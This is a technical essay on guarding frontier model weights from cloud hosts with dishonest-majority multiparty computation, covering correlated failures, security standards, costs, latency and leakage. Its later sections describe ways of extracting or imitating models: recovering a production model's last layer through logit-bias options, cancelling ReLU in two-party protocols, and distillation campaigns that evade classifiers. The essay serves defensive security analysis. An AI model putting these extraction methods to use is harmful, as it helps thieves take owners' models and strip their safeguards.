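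A common cause does much less harm to the dishonest-majority protocol if it spares one host. Suppose the 2% event compromises only two of the three hosts. An attacker would still have to compromise the third separately, so the probability of losing the weights is only about 0.3%. The honest-majority protocol fails once two hosts are compromised, so its risk stays at 4.7%. An owner therefore gains most from finding one host that has as little as possible in common with the others.

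The 2% is an assumption, and an owner would find it hard to estimate the real figure. Shared software is probably the most obvious common cause. The parties would normally run the same MPC program, on similar operating systems and with many of the same libraries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. It concludes that capable attackers probably know several unreported flaws at any time. Finding a flaw takes substantial resources, but reusing it takes very few, so a group that has broken into one host this way can probably break into the next.

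MPC also gives attackers a new route, because the parties must continually accept messages from one another, and a compromised party could send messages that exploit a bug in the others' software. The security proof doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that the honest parties' software works as designed. The owner could commission two independent versions of the program, but they would have to be fully compatible, and each would need its own security review.

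The hosts may also use the same chips. Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 92%, so a flaw in Nvidia's drivers or firmware could affect all three hosts. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which would give an owner some variety if it could adapt its software to them.

Administrators are harder to keep separate than they seem. One real attack that RAND cites breached Okta, which manages logins for other firms, and affected hundreds of its customers. The owner can also create a common cause of failure. If one team can send software updates to every party, anyone who steals that team's passwords can use an update to make every party hand over its shares.

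A legal order could have the same effect. The three largest clouds are run by American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), so the US government could order all three to hand over their shares and forbid them to tell the owner. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also demand data that these companies store abroad. A host in another jurisdiction would help as long as the two governments didn't cooperate. But if the owner is in the same country as the hosts, the government could order the owner to hand over the weights, whichever hosts the owner had chosen.

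### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 report also defines five security levels for protecting model weights against increasingly capable attackers. Each level has a list of recommended measures drawn from interviews with security experts and staff at AI companies. At the lowest level, the owner may use a standard cloud. From level three up, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and the machines that store them may not be shared with other organisations.

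Level four is for owners who expect attacks by states. The weights must be on physically separate equipment, kept at least in its own room, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this. Level five is meant to defend against the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach it yet, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to get there.

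None of these lists includes MPC. RAND asks for "multiparty authorization", but this means that at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code. At the higher levels, it relies on isolation, TEEs and limits on how much data can leave. For level five, it recommends developing tamperproof devices that would store the weights and run the model but couldn't output the weights. They would resemble the hardware modules that already protect valuable cryptographic keys.

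Limits on outgoing data are hard to combine with MPC. At level four, RAND suggests that everything leaving the protected equipment in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. In Mosformer's test with the smallest GPT-2, a single short prompt took an average of roughly 12 gigabytes of traffic per server. If each server had a yearly limit of 50 gigabytes, a handful of these prompts would use it up.

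This traffic reveals nothing about the weights to anyone who lacks the other shares, but the limit is there in case somebody takes over the machine. An attacker who controlled one party could hide that party's shares in such heavy traffic, then do the same at the other parties.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in the same direction in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for level five, published in March with contributions from security staff at several AI companies. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their design puts the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. The design is meant for developing models and using them inside the company, so it has no machines that the public can reach.

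The design doesn't use MPC either. The closest measure it suggests is splitting cryptographic secrets among several people, so that no one person can carry out sensitive operations on the weights. It requires each enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. If every party counted as an enclave, these rules would prevent parties in different buildings from running a protocol together. Parties in the same building could do so, but they would probably share guards and administrators.

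Both documents nevertheless use the reasoning behind dishonest-majority protocols. Thiergart and colleagues require traffic between facilities to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level three, four at level four and eight at level five, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. An owner could treat MPC between separate firms as one of these layers, but MPC inside a single cloud wouldn't count as a separate layer against that cloud, because it fails together with the cloud's own controls.

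### What separate control is still worth

Splitting the weights among legally separate firms helps against thieves even if the firms aren't fully independent, because an employee of one cloud has no account at another and each firm has its own security team that might notice a break-in. This matters because an owner is probably more likely to lose its weights to a thief than to a decision by a cloud company's board. The company's management would risk its whole business by stealing a customer's model, while a single employee or an outside thief has much less to lose.

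RAND's experts estimated that attackers in the middle of five capability categories would have a 60% to 80% chance of bribing or recruiting an insider at a given target, and that the most capable attackers would have a chance above 80%. If the chance is 70% at each firm and the attempts are independent, an attacker who needs an insider at all three firms succeeds 34% of the time. At 90%, the attacker succeeds 73% of the time. So separate firms would roughly halve the risk from mid-level attackers but do much less against a leading state. These figures leave out the chance that somebody reports an attempt, which rises with the number of attempts.

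By this reasoning, MPC has some value even inside one cloud. It does not protect the weights from the cloud company, but an employee who can reach only one machine, or any of the intruders that Jain and colleagues describe, would get only one party's shares. An owner worried about such people should compare MPC with simpler precautions, such as RAND's rule that several people must approve every copy of the weights. Such a rule is much cheaper, but on a rented cloud the host may have to enforce it, and people at the host could waive or bypass it. If the weights are split among separate firms, nobody at one firm can waive the need for another firm's shares.

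## Whether the cost can fall far enough for a frontier model

Splitting the weights among several clouds is useful only if the clouds can run the model at a price and speed that customers accept. Each cloud has to store its shares, do arithmetic on them, send data to the others, and wait for their messages before it can continue. Spending more can add storage, processors and, up to a point, network capacity, but it can't make messages travel faster, so the waiting may be the hardest part to reduce.

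### Storage and arithmetic

In MD-ML, Yuan and colleagues use 64-bit values plus 64 extra bits that protect the tags, so a share takes 16 bytes. Each party also holds a 16-byte share of the tag, for a total of 32 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would take up 32 terabytes at every party, compared with 1 terabyte for the ordinary model at 8 bits per weight. Each party would need 227 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, to hold its shares, while the ordinary model would fit on eight.

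The owner could save some of this space. All but one of the parties can expand their shares of the weights from short secret seeds, and the owner chooses the last party's shares so that all the shares add up to the weights. But the parties with seeds would have to regenerate terabytes of shares for every token, and the secrecy of the weights would also depend on the security of the pseudorandom generator that expands the seeds.

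The arithmetic grows more than the storage. A party does four multiplications per weight, two that a Beaver triple requires and two for its share of the tag. The numbers are 128 bits long, whereas GPUs get most of their speed from multiplying numbers of 8 or 16 bits. A 128-bit number consists of sixteen 8-bit pieces, and multiplying two such numbers modulo 2^128 takes 136 products of pieces. So a party does over 500 small multiplications per weight, compared with one in the ordinary model.

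Many large models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Llama 4, for example, has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion per token. Which weights are used depends on the token, which is secret, so revealing the choice would tell the parties something about the prompt. To keep it hidden, they have to compute with all the weights or run a further protocol to fetch the right ones in secret.

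### Why the nonlinear steps take so much communication

Matrix multiplication is fairly direct on shares, but the other steps in a transformer are harder. Activation functions such as ReLU and SiLU treat a number differently depending on its sign or size. Normalisation divides a layer's activations by a measure of their typical size, which takes a square root and a division. Softmax turns attention scores, which measure how relevant each earlier token is, into positive proportions that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. Programs normally subtract the largest score first to keep the numbers small, and finding it requires comparisons.

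An ordinary processor can find the sign of a number in one instruction, but this is difficult when the number is split into shares. For example, −5 is 96 modulo 101, which can be split into the shares 60, 22 and 14. If the last share were 24 instead, the secret would be 5. No party can tell from its own share whether the secret is negative, because the sign depends on the sum of all the shares, including the carries from one digit to the next. The parties therefore have to work through the number bit by bit.

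In MD-ML, the parties compare a public masked number with the mask, whose bits they hold as shares. For a 64-bit number, this takes 126 single-bit multiplications, and each party sends about 2 kilobytes over eight rounds. To open the result of an ordinary multiplication, each party sends 16 bytes in one round. Preparing a comparison took far more data, about 161 kilobytes in Yuan and colleagues' test.

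Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, has 64 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head computes a score for every earlier token. With 1,024 tokens of context, each new token requires about 4.2 million scores, and finding the largest score in every head takes nearly as many comparisons. With MD-ML's method, each party would send almost 9 gigabytes per new token for these comparisons, not counting the exponentials that follow.

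Even an ordinary multiplication has a nonlinear part. Protocols store fractions as whole numbers, such as 1.5 as 150 and 2.5 as 250. The product of these is 37,500, which the parties have to truncate to 375. If each party truncates its own share, carries can again make the result inexact. Xu and colleagues found that these truncations, together with conversions between encrypted numbers and shares, accounted for over 80% of the data BumbleBee sent.

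The nonlinear steps matter most when the rest of the protocol is fast. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, examined systems with three servers or a trusted dealer. With 2,048 tokens, comparisons, truncations and similar steps took over 88% of the running time. When a model generates its answer one token at a time, multiplying by the weights takes most of the time instead, so a protocol for a language model has to handle both the nonlinear steps and the multiplications efficiently.

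### What MD-ML moved out of the client's way

MD-ML speeds up the online phase. For a layer with an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by a vector of activations takes about 67 million products. The older method opens two masked numbers for every product, so each party sends about 134 million numbers. With MD-ML, each party sends 8,192, one for each row of the matrix.

This works because MD-ML gives every secret number its own mask in advance. Suppose the activation 5 has the mask 20, so everyone will learn the masked value 25. The Beaver triple for this product needs the activation masked with the triple's own random number, say 30. Before the prompt arrives, the parties open the difference between the two masks, 10, which reveals neither mask. Once they know the 25, they can add 10 without sending anything and get 35, which is 5 + 30. Each party can then compute its shares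 of all 8,192 products for one row, add them up, and send a single masked number for the total.

So the parties still open about 134 million numbers, but beforehand, and they also have to make 67 million triples. Yuan and colleagues measured this preparation for 65,536 products. The example matrix has 1,024 times as many, so the table shows their measurements multiplied by 1,024.

| One 8,192 by 8,192 matrix times one vector | Older method | MD-ML |
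|---|---|---|
| Numbers each party sends online | 134 million | 8,192 |
| The same in bytes | 2.1 GB | 131 KB |
| Data sent in preprocessing | 1.2 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Preprocessing time on a local network | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Preprocessing time over a long distance | 2.7 days | 3.4 days |

The parties can't reuse the triples, so they would have to make new ones for every token. A trillion weights would fill about 15,000 such matrices, and two servers like those in the test would need almost four years on a local network to make the triples for a single token. Newer ways of making triples need much less communication, so nobody would run a large model this way today, but the estimate shows that the online time is a poor guide to the total time.

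The online saving also depends on reusing the shared weights across prompts. In a test with a 1,000 by 2,048 matrix, MD-ML sent 31 megabytes and the older method sent 66, a far smaller difference than the theory predicts. Those totals include the traffic from sharing the matrix, which, at 16 bytes for each of 2 million weights, makes up nearly all of MD-ML's total. A real service would share the weights once and keep them for later prompts.

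Yuan and colleagues ran complete image classifiers on two cloud servers with 16 virtual processors each. The deepest was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. In the online phase alone, classifying one very small picture took 25.8 seconds on a local network and 362.9 seconds on a simulated long-distance one, with 4.15 gigabytes of traffic. The long-distance link carried 100 megabits per second, so sending 4.15 gigabytes would take about 330 seconds, and bandwidth probably explains most of the slowdown.

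Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2020 comparison on MobileNet, another image classifier, in which a dishonest-majority protocol took 277 times as long as an honest-majority one. MD-ML later improved on that dishonest-majority protocol, so the figure is an early baseline.

### Faster comparisons, more parties and cheaper checks

MD-SONIC (2025) reduces the traffic from comparisons. When two parties multiply single bits in MD-ML, they open two 65-bit numbers to get a one-bit result. MD-SONIC keeps bits in a more compact kind of share and converts between the two kinds when necessary. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares MD-SONIC and MD-ML, run on the same machine, with the paper's own system. The largest network tested was AlexNet, and the times again exclude preprocessing.

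On small photographs, MD-ML sent 1,505 megabytes and MD-SONIC sent 45, a reduction by a factor of 34. The running time fell by only a quarter on a simulated local network, from 198 to 148 seconds, and by about half on a slow one, from 314 to 161 seconds, because the parties still had to compute and wait for each other.

The absolute times are hard to compare with those from other papers. Yuan and colleagues reported 2 seconds for MD-ML running AlexNet on a local network, while Wang, Chang and colleagues measured 198 seconds on the same kind of network with images of the same size. The two teams used different hardware and, judging by the traffic, different versions of AlexNet. The ratios within one test are more reliable, though a team has no particular reason to tune its rivals' code.

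Both tests used two parties. Most work on inference with a dishonest majority also uses two, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026). An owner who wants to spread the weights over more hosts needs protocols whose overhead doesn't rise too steeply as hosts are added.

*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language models. In earlier frameworks with malicious security, the traffic for nonlinear steps grew with the square of the number of parties, so going from two parties to seven multiplied it by about 12. In SMASH, it grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the same increase would multiply it by 3.5. Lv and colleagues report that SMASH runs up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier frameworks, including MD-ML. On the conference's web page, the largest reduction in communication appears as "103×", but n² also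 appears as "n2", so the intended figure may be 10³, or 1,000. These best-case ratios don't establish that SMASH can run a large model in a reasonable time, because the abstract gives no model sizes or running times and doesn't specify whether the ratios include preprocessing.

*Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ* (Li and Song, 2026) reduces the communication needed for each multiplication. With n parties, malicious security previously required either sending at least 10n numbers per multiplication or using additional homomorphic encryption. The new protocol sends 4n, the same as the best semi-honest protocol of this type, so three parties would send 12 numbers in total instead of 30. It checks the whole computation instead of putting a tag on every intermediate value, and the traffic for this check grows more slowly than the computation.

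Li and Song's result is a count of messages, and their abstract doesn't mention running a model. The count assumes that a pseudorandom correlation generator supplies the triples and some related random numbers without further communication. The parties would still have to expand their seeds, and the 4n doesn't include that computing time.

Making the triples is also becoming more efficient. *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples* (Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues, 2026) reduces the growth in overhead from the cube of the number of parties to the square. Going from three parties to seven would then multiply the overhead by about 5 instead of 13.

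### Independent hosts tend to be far apart

A language model computes one layer and one token at a time, so the parties can't send all their messages at once. For each token, Qwen3-32B needs 257 matrix steps in sequence, four in each of its 64 layers and one at the end. In Maverick, the masking system by Merbaum and colleagues, the trusted machine waits for a round trip at each of these steps. Parties that run MPC step by step must exchange messages at least as often.

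They also need rounds for the nonlinear steps. Finding the largest of 1,024 scores by comparing them in pairs takes ten stages. With MD-ML's comparison, each stage takes nine rounds, eight to compare the numbers and one to select the larger. Over 64 layers, this comes to 5,760 rounds per token. The table shows the delays if every round takes a full round trip, as it does when one party collects the shares and sends back their sum. The parties could halve the delays by sending their shares directly to each other. The distances are based on a signal speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond, the approximate speed in optical fibre.

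| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Delay per token from matrix steps | Delay per token from finding the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 0.26 s | 5.8 s |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 2.6 s | 58 s |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 12.9 s | 288 s |

Protocols with fewer rounds would shorten these delays, but faster processors would not. SMASH's online phase needs only a constant number of rounds, though presumably for each operation and not for a whole model.

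The owner wants hosts with as little in common as possible, but such hosts tend to be further apart, which increases the delay. Competing clouds have data centres in Northern Virginia, where a round trip between them could take about a millisecond, but these hosts answer to the same courts and may depend on the same power grid. Hosts in different countries are usually further apart, but Frankfurt and Zurich are only about 300 kilometres from each other, a distance that would add at least 0.8 seconds per token for the matrix steps. Neighbouring countries often cooperate in legal matters, however, so an owner who worries about government orders would probably have to choose hosts further away and accept a slower service.

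Another family of protocols avoids most of the waiting. The parties jointly prepare a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the computation that a machine can evaluate without further messages. Goyal, Li and colleagues study such protocols in *Dishonest Majority Constant-Round MPC with Linear Communication from DDH*, for settings where up to n − 1 of the n parties are malicious. The number of rounds doesn't depend on how many layers the model has, so hosts on different continents could take part.

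Garbled circuits would need a lot of bandwidth, because each one is safe to use only once. In the standard semi-honest version for two parties, a gate that multiplies two bits takes 32 bytes, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes around a hundred such gates. At that rate, the parties would need over 200 gigabytes of garbled circuit to multiply one 8,192 by 8,192 matrix for one token. *Dishonest Majority Multi-Party Arithmetic Garbling with Constant Rate* (Gu, Li and Shi, 2026) garbles arithmetic directly instead of breaking it into gates for single bits. This should suit neural networks better, but the circuit would still grow with the number of multiplications.

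### Language models on servers that already have the weights

Several systems now run language models much larger than MD-ML's classifiers, or run small ones much faster. Most let the host see the weights, so an owner can't use their speeds to estimate how fast a dishonest-majority protocol between clouds would run.

In *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, Xu and colleagues present BLB, a system that merges neighbouring steps of a transformer so that the parties convert between encryption and shares less often. BOLT needed almost 60 gigabytes of communication for a single input to BERT-base. In their tests on BERT-base, BERT-large and GPT2-base, BLB reduced communication by a factor of up to 21 compared with BOLT and up to 2 compared with BumbleBee. With GPUs doing the homomorphic encryption, it was up to 13 times as fast as BOLT and up to 1.8 times as fast as BumbleBee. In all three systems, the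 server has the unencrypted model.

The same is true of the fastest fully homomorphic systems, in which the client encrypts its prompt and the server computes on it without help. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 GPUs. Processing a prompt of 4,096 tokens took 85 seconds, and each token of the answer took 33 seconds, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 55 minutes. Only the last 128 tokens of the prompt were encrypted. The client and server exchange few messages, so the distance between them hardly affects the speed, but the server multiplies the encrypted activations by weights that it can read.

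An owner could in principle encrypt the weights too, but Park and colleagues point out that multiplying two encrypted matrices takes much more computation than multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one. The owner would also have to decide who holds the decryption key. The client needs to decrypt the answer, and if the same key also decrypts the weights, a host with a customer account could decrypt them. The owner could split the key among several parties who decrypt each answer together, but protecting the weights would again depend on at least one of those parties being honest.

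*Puma* comes closer to what the owner needs because it can keep the weights as shares, but it took five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. The survey *From Models to Services* concluded in November 2026 that most tests of cryptographic inference still use BERT-sized or smaller models, and that it still takes orders of magnitude longer than ordinary inference.

### The optimists' case

Dishonest-majority protocols have improved quickly. Classifying one full-size photograph with AlexNet over a long-distance network took more than eight hours with MD-ML's 2019 predecessor and just over three minutes with MD-ML, a 158-fold speedup in five years. Both times exclude preprocessing. On a local network, the speedup was 11-fold, from 81 to 7 seconds.

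Better hardware should also help. Yuan and colleagues ran MD-ML on ordinary processors and suggest hardware acceleration as a next step. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes an effort to design hardware, software and algorithms together, and reports progress towards private computation at the scale of large language models. GPUs and specialised chips can speed up arithmetic and encryption, but MD-SONIC suggests that removing one bottleneck often exposes another.

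Owners can also adapt their models to MPC. Rathee and colleagues fine-tuned language models so that secure inference ran 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast. One of their methods merges several attention heads into one larger head. This keeps the amount of ordinary arithmetic the same but produces fewer attention scores, so softmax needs fewer comparisons and exponentials. Their other methods, like SPRINT's, need a public base model. The adapted models typically kept only a little over 90% of the original's performance, so a frontier model adapted this way might lose its lead.

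Some changes reduce accuracy less. Zhao and Fang handle outliers, the few unusually large activations in a language model, separately and without retraining the model, so that the nonlinear steps cover a smaller range of numbers. This made softmax over five times as fast, and normalisation and the SiLU activation function about twice as fast. Polynomial substitutes for ReLU work only if the activations stay in a narrow range, and earlier training methods for keeping them there reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Wang, Chang and colleagues reduced the drop to at most 0.5 points by starting from the original model's weights and training the new model to imitate the original. They did this for image classifiers, and a much larger language model might be harder to retrain.

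Researchers are working on more efficient nonlinear steps in other settings too. *FuseFSS* translates a language model's nonlinear functions into a few reusable operations, but it relies on two servers that don't collude. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds inference with malicious security around a lightweight way of comparing numbers.

Batching could reduce the cost per token considerably. If the parties process 100 prompts together, they read their shares of the weights once instead of 100 times, and all the prompts go through the same rounds of communication. The service can then handle many more clients, although none of them gets an answer sooner.

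The parties might even avoid making a new triple for every weight and token. They can keep the same mask on a weight, because the weight is the same for every prompt and opening the same masked number twice reveals nothing new. For each new vector of activations, they would then need only a new mask and shares of that mask multiplied by the matrix of old masks. With an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, that is about 16,000 new numbers instead of 67 million triples. The parties would still have to compute the product in secret. Yuan and colleagues explain that the usual method for doing this when parties may be malicious can't take masks that are already fixed, because it randomises its inputs as part of its security check. Somebody would have to design a different, efficient check before an owner could count on this saving.

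Puma takes five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take 12 hours per token. Protecting against a malicious dishonest majority takes roughly ten times as long, which would bring this to five days. To generate one token per second, the protocol would have to become roughly 430,000 times as fast. That would take 13 years if protocols sped up by a factor of 2.8 per year, the rate of MD-ML's long-distance gain, and 27 years at the rate of its gain on a local network. If protocols became ten times as fast every year, six years would be enough.

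A more favourable starting point is SIGMA, which Rathee and colleagues described in 2024 as the most efficient secure inference protocol. They put its overhead at 73 times ordinary inference. Multiplying that by ten gives about 730, which efficiency gains of 2.8 times per year would offset in six or seven years. But SIGMA requires a trusted dealer and semi-honest parties, and replacing the dealer could easily add more than a factor of ten, because the dealer does the work that makes dishonest-majority protocols slow.

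These projections are very uncertain. Past gains came partly from moving work into preprocessing, which researchers can't keep doing, and frontier models may keep growing. But batching would spread much of the overhead over many prompts, and some customers could accept a slow service. A client who wants a 1,000-token report overnight can wait 43 seconds for each token, which lowers the required improvement from 430,000-fold to about 10,000-fold.

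A client in a live conversation can't wait that long. At one token per second, 257 sequential exchanges per token leave 3.9 milliseconds for each. If every exchange takes a full round trip, the hosts have to be within 390 kilometres of one another, even if their computers take no time.

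## What leaks even if the protocol works perfectly

Even if an owner finds hosts that are fast enough and at least one of them stays honest, clients can still learn about the weights through ordinary use. The answers they receive depend on the weights, and MPC doesn't hide what those answers reveal.

Even a perfectly secure protocol can't protect the weights of a single-layer model that multiplies the client's input x by a matrix W and returns y = Wx. Suppose the rows of W are (7, 2, 4) and (1, 5, 3). A client who sends (1, 0, 0) gets back (7, 1), which is the first column. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the other two columns, so three queries reveal all six weights. With an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, 8,192 queries would reveal all 67 million weights.

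A deep model that returns only text is much harder to recover. The client can't send (1, 0, 0), because the model accepts only tokens and turns each one into a fixed list of numbers. The nonlinear steps between layers discard information (ReLU turns both −3 and −8 into 0). The text also shows only which token the model chose at each step, not the score it gave each candidate.

The amount of text needed is another obstacle to copying the weights from the model's answers. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token of an answer carries at most 16.6 bits. A trillion 8-bit weights contain 8 trillion bits, so copying them exactly would take at least 480 billion tokens of answers, unless the weights can be compressed.

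### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Some services return more than text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used this extra output to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer turns a list of activations, whose length is the model's width, into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The width was 2,048 for babbage, far less than the size of the vocabulary, so the scores can't vary freely. Once a client has collected 2,048 independent lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The client can therefore find the width by counting how many independent lists it can collect. The lists also reveal the layer's weights, but with the columns mixed together in an unknown way.

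OpenAI's service reported probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but let clients raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this option to bring the whole vocabulary into the top five, a few tokens at a time. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

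The attack recovers only the last layer, which is a small part of a model. In LLaMA-65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that layer holds 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the steps before it are nonlinear, but they did not prove that it was impossible.

An owner who uses MPC still has to decide which numbers the parties open. If the parties open only the chosen token and clients can't adjust the scores, this attack doesn't work in its current form.

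The owner also has to control what clients can enter. Earlier attacks recovered small networks completely by measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Carlini and colleagues give token inputs as one reason these attacks fail on language models, but a protocol could accidentally remove that obstacle. In *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026), the client's prompt enters as a matrix of real numbers, and the security proof assumes that the client follows the protocol. A dishonest client could enter numbers that don't correspond to any text. To prevent this, the parties could accept only token numbers and look up the matching activations inside the protocol, or check that the client's input is valid.

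### Imitating the model instead

A thief may not need the weights if an imitation is good enough. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity attacks, where the copy must match the original on every input, from accuracy attacks, where it only has to perform about as well on certain tasks. Distillation is an accuracy attack. The thief trains another model on the original's answers to many prompts, and the new model has different weights and often a different architecture.

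In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers in September. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the September totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
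|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI reached a similar view that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

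These counts measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already harvested. But Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If Alibaba's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they contained 151 billion tokens in total, less than a third of the minimum needed to copy a trillion weights exactly. Imitation can therefore succeed with far less text than it would take to reconstruct the original weights.

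If a competitor can get most of a model's value through distillation, keeping the weights from the host is worth less to the owner. It still helps, because a thief with the weights has the whole model at once and can remove its safeguards, while a distiller has to get past them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to models it considered less well protected.

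MPC also closes one route to distillation. A host that runs a model without MPC could record every client's prompts and answers and train on them, without querying the model itself. With MPC, it would see only shares. But resellers, who pass their own customers' prompts to the service, could still read both the prompts and the answers. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks, and MPC would do nothing to prevent it.

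### Spotting extraction when nobody can read the prompts

Keeping prompts secret protects distillers as well as honest clients. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, and the distillation campaign becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts in requests. If the parties hold every prompt as shares, neither the owner nor the hosts can directly compare prompts across accounts or run such classifiers on them.

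The model's owner would still have data about the accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company, none of which requires reading prompts. The owner could also check customers' identities and look for shared payment methods or coordinated timing. But distillers make these signals less reliable by using API keys stolen from legitimate companies and by mixing their requests with those of unrelated customers.

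A limit on queries is easy to enforce in a dishonest-majority protocol, because every party must take part in each run and a single honest party can refuse once the limit is reached. The owner could issue a signed, single-use ticket for each prompt, which the honest party would require before taking part. Even a host with a customer account couldn't exceed the limit.

However, limits only make distillation more expensive. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have required about 30,000 accounts, and Anthropic had already found a single reseller network with more than 20,000.

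The parties could also run a classifier on the shares of the prompt and reveal only its verdict. This would be slow by ordinary standards, but it would add little to the total time because a classifier with 100 million weights is 10,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion. To catch campaigns whose individual prompts look harmless, the classifier could sort prompts into, say, 1,000 types of task. The parties would keep a secret count of each type for every account or group of linked accounts, which they can update without communicating. Once a day, they would reveal only whether any count had passed a limit.

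Carlini and colleagues warn that a shared pool of all users' queries, which some defences need, creates serious privacy risks. MPC would reduce those risks, since no party could read the pool. The parties would still learn something about clients' prompts, even if only one bit.

Distillers would try to get around such a classifier. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then scaled up the techniques that worked. Anthropic's investigators could study these attempts because they could read them. With MPC, they would learn that a count had passed its limit but not which wording had worked, so the classifier would be harder to improve.

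Other defences restrict what the model returns. The steps a model writes down before answering are valuable training data, and Claude now gives clients a summary of them. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests fear of distillation was the likely reason. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the decline to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning.

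MPC is well suited to hiding a model's reasoning from clients, because the parties can keep the reasoning as shares and open only the answer. A client could still prompt the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, as Alibaba did by adding a fixed instruction to every request.

A service that runs in a TEE and hides prompts from its operators faces the same problem but can solve it with less computation. The program in the TEE can read the prompts, run classifiers at ordinary speed and report only the classifications. The attestation would let clients check that the program reports nothing else.

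### How a cheating client can learn more than the answers

With a semi-honest protocol, a client that cheats can learn much more than the answers reveal. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a client could extract a model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only answers.

The attack applies to two-party protocols in which the client and the server each hold a share of the activations after every layer. The client can change an activation by changing its own share. Suppose an activation is −3, which ReLU would turn into 0. If the client adds 10 to its share before the ReLU, the activation becomes 7, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client then subtracts 10 from its share, and the activation is −3 again. The client can do this without knowing the activation, as long as it adds a number large enough to make the activation positive.

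The client can cancel ReLU throughout the network in this way. Only multiplication and addition remain, so the client can work out the weights by solving linear equations, much as with y = Wx. According to *MUSE*, the slides for a talk on the same work by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, the attack recovers the weights exactly. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on the network's depth.

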